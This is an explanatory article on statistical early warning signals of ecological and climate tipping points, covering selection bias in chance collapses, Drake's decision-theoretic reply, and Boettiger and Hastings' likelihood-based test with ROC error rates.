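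Ordinary fluctuations in the indicator can be large, and they could also help a fall produce a rising signal. Boettiger (2013), in *Null Distribution Width Minor Puzzle*, took a single run of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is stable by construction, and computed the trend in its variance over longer and longer stretches. The trend, measured by tau, was 0.64 for the first 3,000 observations, −0.68 for the first 8,000 and −0.55 for all 20,000. Using only every fiftieth observation left the final value almost unchanged. He concluded that the sample was too short for tau to settle. Observing the same stretch more often can reveal a fast fall, but making tau much more stable requires a record that covers more recovery times.

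Detrending also affects the size of the bias, because subtracting a flexible curve removes much of the final descent from the residuals. Dakos and colleagues detrended their records, so the simulated distributions can't be used directly to correct their results.

### Would ending the record earlier remove the bias?

If the bias comes from the last few moments before the threshold, researchers could reduce it by ending each record earlier. This should work in the simulation because the conditions never change, so the stretch before the fall resembles any other stretch of the run. Dropping about the last 30 time units would remove most of what raises the indicators.

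Boettiger and Hastings reply that researchers working with a real record cannot know where to cut it. In the simulation, the stable population is known to be 504, so a fall shows up as a departure from that level. But when a real system approaches a bifurcation, the stable state moves. If the parameter *a* rose from 180 to 202 in their model, the stable population would fall from 504 to about 360 before the stable state disappeared. A decline from 500 to 400 could therefore be the start of a chance collapse, or the population following the stable state as the system nears a bifurcation. Cutting off the decline would remove the bias from a chance collapse, but it would discard part of the real approach to a bifurcation.

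During peer review, someone asked whether the stable point could be identified accurately. Boettiger could answer with *Correcting for the mean dynamics* (Boettiger, 2010), an October notebook entry in which he tried describing the moving average with a straight line. In one of his two examples, this failed near the switch, where a researcher has to choose a cut-off. Subtracting the average is not enough either, because the size of the random shocks depends on the size of the population. As the stable population falls from 504 to 360, births and deaths together drop from about 864 to 764 per unit of time. The shocks weaken while recovery slows, which hides part of the expected rise in variance.

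An early cut-off also discards the strongest part of a genuine signal. In the equation used for the lake, the variance is proportional to 1/√a, where a is the safety margin. If the margin shrinks steadily from 1 to zero, the variance has doubled after three-quarters of the time and more than tripled after nine-tenths. A researcher who drops the last quarter of the record sees the variance no more than double, so the early cut-off lowers the detection rate along with the false alarm rate.

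Their reply is right that the exact start of a chance fall can't be read off a record, but researchers don't need it. In the simulation, the fall from 490 to 260 takes about five times the recovery time, which is 1/r, or 3.7 time units. Because the duration grows only with the logarithm of the distance, falls in other systems of this type should also last a small multiple of the recovery time. A slow approach to a bifurcation raises the indicators over a much longer period. Researchers could therefore estimate the recovery time from the early part of the record, remove a stretch ten times that long from the end, and check whether the trend remains.

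For example, if the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.8, the recovery time is about 4.5 observations, so this check would remove 45 observations. That is feasible for a record of 450 but not for the North African dust record, which has only about 30. If a trend remains after the cut, a chance fall is unlikely to explain it, although the trend may still be an ordinary fluctuation in a stable system. If the trend disappears, the result is ambiguous, because a genuine signal that became visible only near the end would disappear too.

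## Could the rise before a chance collapse serve as a warning after all?

Boettiger and Hastings warned that the rise in variance and autocorrelation before chance collapses could mislead people who study old records. John Drake, an ecologist at the University of Georgia who had run extinction experiments on laboratory populations, responded in *Early warning signals of stochastic switching* (2013), a comment in the journal that had published their paper. He argued that if the indicators tend to rise before chance collapses, they could help forecast such collapses.

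### The case for using the bias

Bayes' theorem supports using the signal as a warning, up to a point. Take the 980 healthy lakes from the earlier example, of which 10 collapse by chance. Suppose the signal appears before 6 of those 10 collapses and in 30% of the 970 lakes that survive. Then 297 healthy lakes show the signal, and 6 of them, or 2.0%, collapse. Of the 683 lakes without the signal, 4 collapse, or 0.6%. A lake with the signal is therefore more than three times as likely to collapse as one without it. Conditions did not change in any of these lakes, but someone who only wants to predict collapses doesn't need to know the cause.

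Drake did not claim that such a signal would be reliable. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* reports his argument that using any statistic as a warning requires decision theory, to weigh the strength of the evidence against the costs and benefits of warnings and false positives. In the simplest version, an intervention is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of collapse times the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a collapse would cost $10 million and that an intervention would reliably prevent it. The intervention is then worth up to about $200,000 for a lake with the signal, but only about $59,000 for a lake without it. If it costs $100,000, the manager should use it only where the signal appears, even though 98% of those lakes would have survived without it. If it costs $20,000, the manager should treat every lake, and if it costs $1 million, none of them, so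 the signal does not affect the decision at those prices.

The example assumes that the signal appears early enough to act on. The original simulation could not show this, because its records ran up to the collapse threshold.

### Why chance transitions seemed unpredictable

Boettiger and Hastings cite Ditlevsen and Johnsen's *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010) for the view that forecasting a chance transition is impossible. The standard models support this view, because in both the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process and the simulated population, each random shock is independent of everything before it. Once an observer knows the system's current state and the rates that govern it, its history adds nothing to the forecast. A population that has just fallen from 504 to 350 has the same chance of collapse as one that has hovered around 350 for some time.

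The view that chance transitions come without warning is hard to test on real records. In his reading notes, Boettiger (2013) wrote that Cimatoribus and colleagues disputed Ditlevsen and Johnsen's claim about the abrupt Dansgaard-Oeschger warmings and argued that these events do show warning signals. He then asked whether the events could still be chance transitions. If researchers reclassify every event with a signal as a bifurcation, no record can be evidence against the view. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher knows what caused the collapse.

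### Large deviations that lead nowhere

In their reply, Boettiger and Hastings called Drake's interpretation "too generous". They argued that the pattern appears before any large deviation from the usual state, whether or not a collapse follows. To show this, they repeated the analysis with runs that had moved a certain distance from the stable point, instead of runs that had collapsed.

They first applied this rule to the population model, selecting runs that fell to 250. Kendall's tau again shifted towards positive values for both indicators. This adds little to the original result because 250 is the collapse threshold. Under the model's birth and death rates, a population that reaches 250 has about a 57% chance of dying out before it recovers to 504, so most of the selected runs would have collapsed.

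The second model was an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which has only one stable state, so it cannot collapse into another. With a recovery rate of α = 5 and shocks of strength σ = 3.5, the variance is σ²/2α = 1.225 and the standard deviation is 1.11. Boettiger and Hastings selected runs that reached −4, which is 3.6 standard deviations from the stable point at zero. The process spends about 0.015% of its time below that level. Each run lasted 10 time units, or 50 times the recovery time of 0.2. The average wait to reach −4 is about 105 time units, so roughly 9% of runs should get there. The reply gives the number of runs as 20,000 in the text but 2,000 in the figure caption. The smaller number fits better with the few hundred deviations Boettiger and Hastings were aiming for.

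Tau shifted upwards for both indicators here too. But the values in the full set of runs were also widely spread, so many runs without a large deviation also had a high tau. Boettiger and Hastings attribute this spread to the short records. They analysed only the last 1,500 observations before the deviation, which cover less than four recovery times.

A rising signal therefore does not show that a system has a second state to fall into. This alone does not refute Drake's proposal, because a manager who already knows that a clear lake can turn turbid does not need evidence that a second state exists. For that manager, large deviations that don't end in collapse are false alarms, which decision theory can account for if their frequency is known. The speed of a chance collapse is a more serious problem for the proposal.

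### A long wait and a quick fall

Boettiger and Hastings state that the average wait for a deviation of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the final excursion grows only as log(L/σ). These expressions leave out constants. With the pull α included, the exponent is αL²/σ², which is half the square of L measured in standard deviations.

The table gives the average wait and the excursion time for each level of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, both in multiples of the recovery time. The waits come from the exact formula for the average time to reach a level from the stable point. The excursion times are approximate. Each is the time the process would take, without noise, to return from the level to one standard deviation. This approximates the time taken on the way out because the most likely path out is the return path in reverse.

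| Distance in standard deviations | Average wait | Final excursion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 87 | 1.1 |
| 3.6 (the simulation) | 525 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 141,000 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 28 million | 1.8 |

Doubling the distance from three to six standard deviations makes the wait more than 300,000 times longer, but the excursion only about 1.6 times longer.

Before the excursion begins, the system is fluctuating as it always does, so there is nothing to detect. The warning can therefore last no longer than the excursion, however long the system has been stable. Some of that time passes before the indicators have risen enough for anyone to notice. Boettiger and Hastings point out that the signal and the response both have to be fast. However, a time that is short for the system may be long for its managers. In the population model, a typical fall lasts about five recovery times,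 which is five weeks if the system recovers in a week and a century if it recovers in 20 years. Drake's proposal is therefore more practical for slow systems, provided that someone observes them often enough to see the fall.

### Is it a warning or the start of the collapse?

By the time the indicators rise, the population is already unusually low, which a manager could see by counting the animals. We can use the model's birth and death rates to work out how informative the count alone is. At a population of 350, for example, the next event is a birth with a probability of 51.5%. Calculating the chance of falling to 250 before recovering to 504 is a gambler's ruin problem, like calculating the chance that a player with slightly favourable odds loses a given stake before winning a given amount.

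| Current population | Chance of reaching 250 before recovering to 504 | Typical time to reach 260 if the fall continues |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.06% | 9 time units |
| 350 | 0.7% | 7 time units |
| 300 | 12% | 4 time units |
| 280 | 33% | 3 time units |

For comparison, the chance of reaching 250 in an ordinary stretch of 20 time units is about 0.01%. Drake is right that the risk varies even when the underlying conditions are constant. A population of 350 is in much more danger than usual, and a manager with a cheap remedy might reasonably act on that. But such a population will recover more than 99 times out of 100. The chance of reaching the threshold exceeds one in ten only when the population has fallen about four-fifths of the way there. An alarm at that point is better described as early detection of a collapse in progress than as a forecast.

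It is also unclear what variance and autocorrelation would add to the latest population count. If the rates are known and the count is accurate, these indicators add nothing. In practice, counts contain errors and nobody knows the exact threshold, so earlier observations can help to estimate both the present state and the rates. The trend in an indicator might then be useful, but so might a running average of the population. Comparing the indicators with the latest count and with a running average would be the natural test of Drake's proposal, but Boettiger and Hastings made neither comparison.

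They agreed with Drake that warning signals need a decision-theoretic approach, and added that this means listing the situations that could have produced the data, because the right response depends on the cause. If a fish population is low because of bad luck, restocking it once may be enough to take it out of danger. If it is low because conditions have worsened, the restocked population will decline again unless someone also improves the conditions.

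### When the risk itself changes

Later work has mostly supported the reply for systems under constant conditions. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* compares several ways random disturbances can cause a shift in a model far from its bifurcation points. In simulations, constant but strong noise produced no consistent signals, although weak or moderate signals sometimes appeared.

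A forecast is more plausible when the noise gradually strengthens, a case the same work also considers. In the lake equation with a = 1, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the average wait for a chance transition from about 135,000 time units to about 730. The variance roughly doubles, while the autocorrelation stays the same. A rise in variance alone can therefore be a real warning that chance transitions have become more likely. This does not contradict the reply, which concerned systems whose underlying conditions, including the strength of the noise, stay constant.

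Chance transitions become more likely as a system approaches a bifurcation, so a genuine slowing-down signal warns of both. But there is limited time to detect it. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's calculation for the Atlantic circulation, the bifurcation lies at zero on the scale of their control parameter. With 50 years of data, an analyst can detect increased variance only after the parameter has risen to about −1.2. By about −0.4, the average wait for a chance transition is shorter than the stretch of data needed to detect the increase.

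Signs other than slowing down can also indicate that a shift has become more likely. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe an analogous effect in systems that do not slow down. *Flickering as an early warning signal* considers systems with noise strong enough to push them back and forth between two states while they are still far from a bifurcation. Slowing down is not relevant there, but the brief visits to the other state may be, because they show that a second state exists and that ordinary fluctuations can reach it. A lake can give this kind of warning several times, but a population whose other state is extinction cannot, because it does not recover from zero.

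The question was still open in 2020, when *Chemical contamination mediated regime shifts in planktonic systems* cited Drake's comment and the reply as two sides of a recent debate. In that study, researchers applied the standard indicators to simulated plankton series that preceded a state shift. A rise in such series would not be enough to support Drake, because selecting runs that shifted can produce it. To measure how much warning the indicators give, researchers would have to compute them at fixed times in every run, including those that never shifted, and then see which runs collapse.

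## How does a likelihood-based test for an approaching collapse work?

Comparing runs that collapsed with runs that survived gives the error rates of a warning signal, but it takes many runs. A lake manager usually has only one record of one lake. In their 2012 paper on the limits of detection, Boettiger and Hastings proposed a way to estimate the error rates from that single record. The analyst fits a model of a stable system and a model of a deteriorating system to the record, then uses the fitted models to simulate the runs that nobody observed. The analyst measures how much better the deteriorating model fits, instead of measuring tau.

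### Why not test tau directly?

The standard significance test for Kendall's tau is misleading here because the sliding windows overlap. In a record of 40 observations, a window of 20 has 21 positions, and only the first and last share no data. If the 21 values of the indicator were independent, a stable system would produce a tau of 0.7 or higher less than once in 100,000 records.

Boettiger and Hastings plotted one simulated stable system as an example, and its autocorrelation rose by chance, with a tau of 0.7. When they simulated 500 series from each stable model they had fitted, the values of tau were spread evenly across the range. If tau is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, about 15% of stable systems will have a tau of at least 0.7. Boettiger recalls that the project came partly from the appendices to the 2008 climate study by Dakos and colleagues, where tau also took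 almost any value in simulated stable systems.

The shuffled series that Dakos and colleagues used make a poor comparison, because shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring observations that a real stable system has. Their simulated autoregressive series are better, though they give the false alarm rate but not the detection rate.

Computing a variance over a sliding window half the length of the record also assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout the window, but the hypothesis under test is that the system is changing. The width of the window is arbitrary, and interpolating unevenly spaced data adds artificial autocorrelation. A likelihood calculation needs no window and can use the actual gaps between observations.

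### A stable model and a deteriorating one

The stable model is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, with the recovery rate r, the fixed point θ and the strength of the shocks σ all constant. The deteriorating model starts from the lake equation, dx/dt = a − x², where a is the safety margin. Boettiger and Hastings let the margin shrink in a straight line over time, at a speed m:

a(t) = a₀ − mt

They write r for this margin, but here r remains the recovery rate. They also add an offset θ so that the stable point can lie anywhere on the scale of the data, which puts it at φ = θ + √a. Near that point the system recovers at the rate 2√a, as in the lake example, so the model becomes

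dX = 2√a(t)·[φ(t) − X]dt + σ√φ(t)·dB

This linearised saddle-node model replaces the curved equation with a straight-line approximation around the stable point. The factor √φ in the last term allows for random births and deaths, which cause larger fluctuations in larger populations. An analyst could drop the factor if the noise came from the weather instead. Boettiger and Hastings expect the choice to be hard to settle from data, because the average population size changes little before the bifurcation.

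The deteriorating model has four parameters (a₀, m, θ and σ) and the stable model has three. Setting m to zero turns the deteriorating model into a stable one.

The deteriorating model describes a more specific pattern than rising variance. With a₀ = 1 and m = 0.01, the recovery rate starts at 2, falls to 1.41 after 50 time units and to 1 after 75, and reaches zero at 100, so half of the decline comes in the last quarter of the approach. The average must also fall, by half as much as the recovery rate. In the model, a(t) falls linearly, which would not match a system that speeds up towards its bifurcation at the end. Boettiger and Hastings say that detecting such an approach will generally take more data.

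Anyone reusing the equations should check the constants, because the preprint omits the factor of 2 from the equation for dX, and Boettiger and Hastings repeat the omission in their preprint on the prosecutor's fallacy. The first preprint includes the 2 in a later equation for the expected value of X, as does the authors' code, *Linearized Saddle-Node (LSN) Model* (2019). The 2 is correct because the slope of a − x² at the stable point is −2√a. Leaving it out would make the average fall twice as far for a given loss of recovery rate.

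The variance calculation has a related problem in both the preprint and the code. A pull of strength 2√a removes variance at a rate of 4√a times the current variance, but both use 2√a. For a stable system with evenly spaced observations, the fitted value of σ compensates fully for the difference. For a deteriorating system, the effect on the error rates is probably small, but confirming this would require rerunning the analysis. The code also adds mt to the margin instead of subtracting it, so a negative m means deterioration in the code.

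### The likelihood of a record

The likelihood of a model is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that it assigns to the data. Boettiger and Hastings calculate it one step at a time. Given one observation, each model gives a normal distribution for the next. In the stable model, after a gap Δt, this distribution has

mean = θ + (x − θ)·exp(−rΔt)

variance = (σ²/2r)·[1 − exp(−2rΔt)]

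where x is the earlier observation. In the deteriorating model, r changes during the gap, so a computer has to work out the mean and variance numerically. Multiplying the densities of all the observations gives the likelihood of the whole record, and in practice analysts add their logarithms.

Suppose θ = 0, σ = 1 and Δt = 1, and the latest observation is 1. With a recovery rate of 1, the next observation has an expected value of about 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.66. With a recovery rate of 0.25, the expected value is about 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.89. An observation of 1.2 is then about 1.5 times as probable under slow recovery as under fast recovery, while an observation of 0.3 is about 1.6 times as probable under fast recovery. A single step provides very little evidence, but the small differences add up over a long record.

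Nobody knows the parameters beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that make the record most probable under each model. This is maximum likelihood estimation. The deviance is then twice the difference between the two log likelihoods:

deviance = 2(log L₁ − log L₀)

L₀ is the highest likelihood under the stable model, and L₁ is the highest under the deteriorating model. If the deviance is 6, for example, the record is about 20 times as probable under the best deteriorating model as under the best stable one.

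By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test between two fully specified hypotheses that uses the ratio of their likelihoods has the highest possible detection rate for a given false alarm rate. The guarantee does not strictly apply here, because the analyst first has to estimate the parameters, but it is a reason to expect good results.

The linear approximation is partly a practical choice. Boettiger tried to fit the curved saddle-node equation directly and counts this among the project's dead ends. Boettiger and Hastings say that estimating the nonlinear model is less powerful and less accurate, even if the real system is nonlinear.

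### Simulating the missing runs

A positive deviance alone is not evidence of deterioration. The deteriorating model reduces to the stable one when m is zero, so it never fits worse, and it usually fits a little better because the extra parameter can fit some of the noise. The analyst therefore needs to know how large a deviance to expect from a stable system and from a deteriorating one.

Boettiger and Hastings get both answers by simulation, using a method called a parametric bootstrap. They generate 500 artificial series from the fitted stable model and 500 from the fitted deteriorating model, each with as many observations as the real record. They then fit both models to every series and calculate a deviance for each. The 500 deviances from the stable series show the range of values that can arise by chance when the system is not deteriorating. The other 500 show the range to expect if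 the system is deteriorating at the speed estimated from the record.

Statisticians had long simulated the distribution of deviances for the stable case. Boettiger and Hastings added the distribution for the deteriorating case, which lets analysts estimate how many collapses the test would miss. If the two distributions barely overlap, analysts can tell the two cases apart with a record of this length and quality. If they overlap almost completely, analysts need more data before anyone relies on a warning.

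The procedure takes a lot of computing but little programming. *Tutorial On Likelihood And Roc Methods For Early Warning Signals* (Boettiger, 2013) gives code for fitting both models to a simulated population. According to *simulation example* (2019), a page in the software's documentation, repeating the whole analysis on another record takes about six lines of code.

### The ROC curve

The analyst raises an alarm when the deviance exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, and the deviance exceeds it in 40 of the 500 stable series and 300 of the 500 deteriorating series. The false alarm rate is then 8% and the detection rate is 60%. A lower threshold would catch more of the deteriorating systems but also cause more false alarms.

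The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. A useless indicator gives a diagonal line, because it raises the alarm equally often for both kinds of system. A perfect indicator gives a curve that runs up the left-hand side and then along the top. Any indicator can have an ROC curve, so Boettiger and Hastings could compare the deviance with tau by calculating tau for simulated series from the same two fitted models.

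Boettiger and Hastings prefer the curve to a single significance test because using the usual 5% limit on false alarms means treating a false alarm as worse than a miss. That is often sensible for a scientist announcing a discovery, but a miss may be worse when a fishery is about to collapse. In a conference abstract, *Early warning signals of population collapse*, they leave it to management policy to weigh the two risks, and say that research must first provide a reliable way to measure them.

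ROC curves have since become common, but studies in some fields still rarely report false positive rates. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* systematically reviewed 37 studies, nearly all of which summarised performance by the area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that a randomly chosen system approaching an outbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not. Only one of the 37 reported a false positive rate, which a health department would need to estimate how many unnecessary interventions to expect.

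### The case against AIC

Many ecologists would compare the two models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores each model on its fit, with a penalty for each parameter. The deteriorating model has one extra parameter, so it has the better AIC score whenever the deviance is above 2. Much of AIC's appeal is that it requires no simulation.

Boettiger and Hastings object that AIC has a different purpose. Analysts typically use it to find a model that describes the data adequately without too many parameters. A manager wants to know how often the answer will be wrong, and AIC alone does not give the chance of a false alarm or a missed collapse, or show how much data would be enough.

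We can treat AIC as an alarm with its threshold fixed at a deviance of 2. With plenty of data, standard theory implies that a stable system will exceed this threshold by chance about 16% of the time. AIC doesn't give the detection rate, which could be 20% for one record and 99% for another. Simulations could show where a deviance of 2 falls on the ROC curve, but once the whole curve is available, there is no particular reason to choose that point.

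### Three records

Boettiger and Hastings applied the test to one simulated population, one laboratory population and one ice core.

| Record | Observations | Deviance | How much more probable under the deteriorating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 5.1 | about 13 times |
| *Daphnia* in a chemostat | 16 | 6.0 | about 20 times |
| Glaciation III, Vostok ice core | 121 | 83.9 | about 10¹⁸ times |

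The deteriorating model has the lower AIC in all three cases. Longer records tend to produce larger deviances, so the deviances are hard to compare directly. Boettiger and Hastings warn that the ice core's deviance of 83.9 is due as much to the record's length as to anything else. But length does not explain the whole gap, because the deviance per observation is also highest for the ice core, at about 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the chemostat and 0.13 for the simulation.

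The simulated population has the same kind of births and deaths as in the chance-collapse study, but here the extra deaths start at 100 per unit of time and rise by 0.09 each unit. Boettiger and Hastings describe the model as forced through a bifurcation, but at the printed rate the extra deaths reach only 145 by time 500, when the record ends, short of the bifurcation at about 202. Over that time, the stable population would fall from 730 to about 614, and the recovery rate only from 0.41 to 0.36. Either the printed rate is wrong or the record covers less than half of the approach, in which case we should expect a weak signal.

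The *Daphnia* (water fleas) lived in a laboratory tank, known as H6, where Drake and Griffen were deliberately worsening the conditions. Boettiger and Hastings chose this tank because its variance had risen, so it is a reasonable illustration of the method but poor evidence that such signals are common.

The ice-core record comes from the 2008 climate study by Dakos and colleagues, who found a moderate rise in autocorrelation before this shift that was quite possibly due to chance. Boettiger and Hastings interpolated and detrended the data in nearly the same way to stay close to the original analysis, although they list interpolation among the older method's faults.

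### How often would each test be right?

If the analyst allows false alarms in 5% of stable systems, the tests detect these shares of the deteriorating ones:

| Record | Tau of the variance | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| *Daphnia* in a chemostat | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation III | 5.4% | 100% |

On the two real records, the variance test does no better than raising the alarm at random in one case out of 20. The chemostat's rise in variance, which made it look like a good example, is therefore almost no evidence that its population was deteriorating.

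If the analyst instead insists on detecting 90% of deteriorating systems, these are the false alarm rates:

| Record | Tau of the variance | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% |
| *Daphnia* in a chemostat | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation III | 93% | 0% |

The variance does slightly better in one case, the simulated population, where it gives 49% false alarms and the likelihood-based test gives 55%. This difference may be noise. With 500 simulated series of each kind, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the six-point gap is only just larger than chance would explain. At a 90% detection rate, neither test is much use for that record, since about half of all stable systems would set off an alarm.

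The 0% and 100% for the ice core mean that the test made no errors in 500 simulated series of each kind, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. More importantly, the simulated series come from the two fitted models, so a perfect score shows only that those models are easy to tell apart with 121 observations. It does not show that either model describes the ice core well.

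The comparison also favours the likelihood test, because every simulated series comes from one of the two models that the test fits. Boettiger and Hastings describe this as a best case for both methods, since the deteriorating model contains the slowing down that the variance test assumes. But the variance test uses only the direction of a trend, not the exact equations that produced the data. The likelihood test's advantage could be much smaller with real data that follow neither model.

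### What a manager could do with the chemostat result

If the water fleas were a valuable fish stock and its manager had only these 16 observations, a high threshold would cause false alarms for few stable stocks but miss about two out of three collapses. Lowering the threshold enough to catch nine out of ten collapses would cause false alarms for about a third of stable stocks.

Suppose that before running the test, the manager thinks the stock is as likely to be deteriorating as not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability afterwards:

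| Threshold | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| High (34% detection, 5% false alarms) | 87% | 41% |
| Low (90% detection, 35% false alarms) | 72% | 13% |

Which threshold is better depends on how much it costs to prevent the collapse, relative to the cost of the collapse itself. If closing the fishery for a year would prevent the collapse and cost a quarter as much, closing it is worthwhile whenever the probability of collapse is above 25%. With the high threshold, the manager should then close the fishery whether or not there is an alarm, so the test doesn't affect the decision. With the low threshold, the manager should close it only after an alarm. If closing the fishery instead costs 80% as much as the collapse, only an alarm at the high threshold justifies closing it.

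If only 2% of such stocks are deteriorating, an alarm raises the probability that a stock is deteriorating to 12% at the high threshold and 5% at the low one. The manager would then need a cheap response to an alarm, such as counting the fish more often.

The variance test would hardly help if it were set to detect 90% of stocks approaching collapse. It would also give an alarm for 81% of stable stocks, so an alarm would raise the manager's estimate of the probability that a stock is approaching collapse from 50% to about 53%.

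### When neither model is right

These error rates depend on one of the two models being roughly right. Boettiger and Hastings claim only that one model approximates the system better than the other, not that either is true in detail. They exclude systems that violate the assumptions of both models, such as those that collapse abruptly without slowing down.

There is some evidence that the fitted models need only roughly match the population. The simulated population is nonlinear and gets its noise from individual births and deaths, while the fitted models are linear with normally distributed noise. The test still favoured deterioration, but on only one series. The 61% detection rate comes from series simulated with the fitted linear model, not from repeated runs of the population. A stronger check would be to simulate hundreds of populations with and without rising death rates, run the test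 on each, and count the alarms.

The detection rates also depend on the speed of deterioration estimated from the record. If chance fluctuations make the system appear to deteriorate faster than it does, the simulated series will also deteriorate too fast, and the test will seem more sensitive than it is. This is a particular worry for a record of 16 observations chosen for its rising variance.

In *Summary Paragraph*, a set of early drafting notes, Boettiger (2012) saw an advantage in explicit models. If the system has a different kind of bifurcation from the one the models assume, they will fit badly and the analyst may notice. An analyst who only tracks variance can apply the wrong theory without realising it, because variance can be calculated for any series.

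That safeguard works only if someone checks the fit. The deviance compares the models with each other, and one bad model can easily fit much better than another. A simple check is to subtract the model's expected value from each observation and divide by the expected standard deviation. If the model is right, the results should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with no trend and no growing spread. The analyst should also check the sign of the fitted m. The published function allows the margin to grow as well as shrink, so recovery that gets faster over time could also produce a large deviance.

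Boettiger and Hastings use the saddle-node model for the chemostat, but they cite that experiment, by Drake and Griffen, when discussing transcritical bifurcations, in which a stable point loses its stability instead of vanishing. Recovery also slows before a transcritical bifurcation, but if conditions worsen steadily, the recovery rate typically falls linearly rather than slowly at first and then steeply. An earlier file of their code, *likelihood bifur models*, contains a separate model for this case. Using the saddle-node model may have made little difference with 16 observations, but the error rates for the chemostat depend on that choice.

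Growing noise is probably a more common problem. If the weather becomes more variable while the recovery rate stays the same, the variance will rise and the stable model, with its constant σ, will fit badly. The deteriorating model may fit much better just because it allows the variance to rise. With closely spaced observations, the autocorrelation could reveal the mistake, since stronger shocks do not change it. In the simulated population, the observations are 12.5 time units apart and the correlation between neighbours should be below 0.02 throughout, so slower recovery and stronger shocks would look almost the same. A third model, with constant recovery and growing noise, would be a sensible extension.

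*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. A false alarm rate of 5% calculated from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process does not apply to such systems. It also does not necessarily apply to a stable system that collapsed by chance and whose record was selected because of that collapse, although Boettiger and Hastings reported no bias when they fitted the deteriorating model to their own simulated examples.

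## Do likelihood-based tests escape the selection bias?

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted their deteriorating model to the 266 simulated populations that had collapsed by chance. None of the estimates of m, the speed at which the safety margin shrinks, differed from zero, and the collapsed runs gave the same results as a random sample of runs. Kendall's tau had shifted upwards in the same populations, so the likelihood-based method did better on data for which the older indicators were misleading.

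It is hard to judge how much this proves, because they do not say how they decided whether an estimate differed from zero. With the conventional 5% criterion, even an unbiased method would produce about 13 false positives, and the probability of getting none would be about one in a million. Their criterion was probably much stricter in practice, which would also make a real approach to a bifurcation harder to detect. They do not report how often the test detects a real approach in records of the same length, so the lack of false alarms may only show that it rarely raises any alarm.

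The records may also have been too short. In the code that Boettiger posted in 2013, the records of collapsed runs cover only about five recovery times. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for the error in an estimated autocorrelation implies that a recovery rate estimated from such a record has a standard error of about 0.16, more than half the actual rate of 0.27. A change in the rate within the record is harder to estimate than the rate itself, so Boettiger and Hastings could have missed even a halving of the rate if they fitted the model to records this short.

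### Why a specific pattern is harder to imitate

An analyst who uses tau counts any steady rise in an indicator as a signal. The deteriorating model is much more specific, requiring recovery to slow from the start of the record, gently at first and steeply at the end, and variance to rise by the amount that the slower recovery implies. Fluctuations above and below the average should both last longer. In a chance collapse, recovery stays normal until the last few recovery times, and then the system makes one long movement in a single direction. Boettiger and Hastings attribute their result to the model's rigidity.

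The model constrains the average especially tightly. As a system deteriorates, the average in the model falls by half as much as the recovery rate, whatever units the data use. For a population counted in individuals, with a recovery rate of 0.27, a complete loss of stability would lower the average by about 0.13 individuals. A chance fall of 250 individuals therefore can't be explained in the model as a decline in the stable population.

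The model cannot properly describe a real approach to the bifurcation either, though, unless the analyst rescales the data. In the same simulated population, worsening conditions would lower the stable level from 504 to about 360. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use a similar model with an extra parameter, which lets the average fall by any amount for a given loss of recovery rate. This makes their model more realistic, but it could also make it easier to mistake a chance fall for deterioration.

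### A chance fall still leaves a trace

Boettiger and Hastings warn that their result is not evidence that the method is immune to the bias. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that a stable system drifts L standard deviations from its stable point along the most likely path. The stable model gives this path a low probability, because the system moves against the pull all the way. Without the pull, the same path is more probable. The fall lowers the log likelihood by about L²/2 under the stable model and by L²/8 without the pull, and the deviance is twice the difference:

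deviance from the fall ≈ 3L²/4

This is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. The deteriorating model requires recovery to slow gradually, so it can capture only part of the gain, and refitting the stable model to the record reduces the gap further. But the formula roughly indicates which results a chance fall could explain.

| Record | Deviance | Size of fall needed, in standard deviations |
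|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| *Daphnia* in a chemostat | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Glaciation III | 83.9 | 10.6 |

A stable system makes a move of 2.8 standard deviations in under 90 recovery times on average. Anyone who selects records that end in such a move should therefore expect some deviances of a few units, even if nothing is deteriorating. A move of 10.6 standard deviations is practically impossible for a stable system, so if the ice-core result is a false alarm, the cause must be something other than a chance fall.

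The formula also makes the result of zero out of 266 rather surprising. In those simulations, the collapse threshold is more than six standard deviations below the stable population, so a fall could add as much as 29 to the deviance. Short records would explain why it did not. When the fall takes up most of a record, it leaves little normal behaviour for comparison, and the stable model can fit the whole record with a low recovery rate. Fitting both models to much longer records of the same collapses would show whether the bias returns.

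### Selection in the demonstrations

All three records that Boettiger and Hastings used to demonstrate the test came from systems known to be deteriorating or to have shifted. They did not apply the test to any real system that stayed stable, although the chemostat experiment included control populations that would have been suitable.

Their choice of a chemostat with rising variance is also a problem, because rising variance is one of the things the deteriorating model fits. If a test with a 5% false alarm rate were run on ten stable tanks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%, and a researcher looking for the most striking tank would probably pick one that set off an alarm. The real tank was deteriorating, so its alarm was correct, but success on a hand-picked tank can't show how often the test would have detected deterioration in the tanks they didn't choose.

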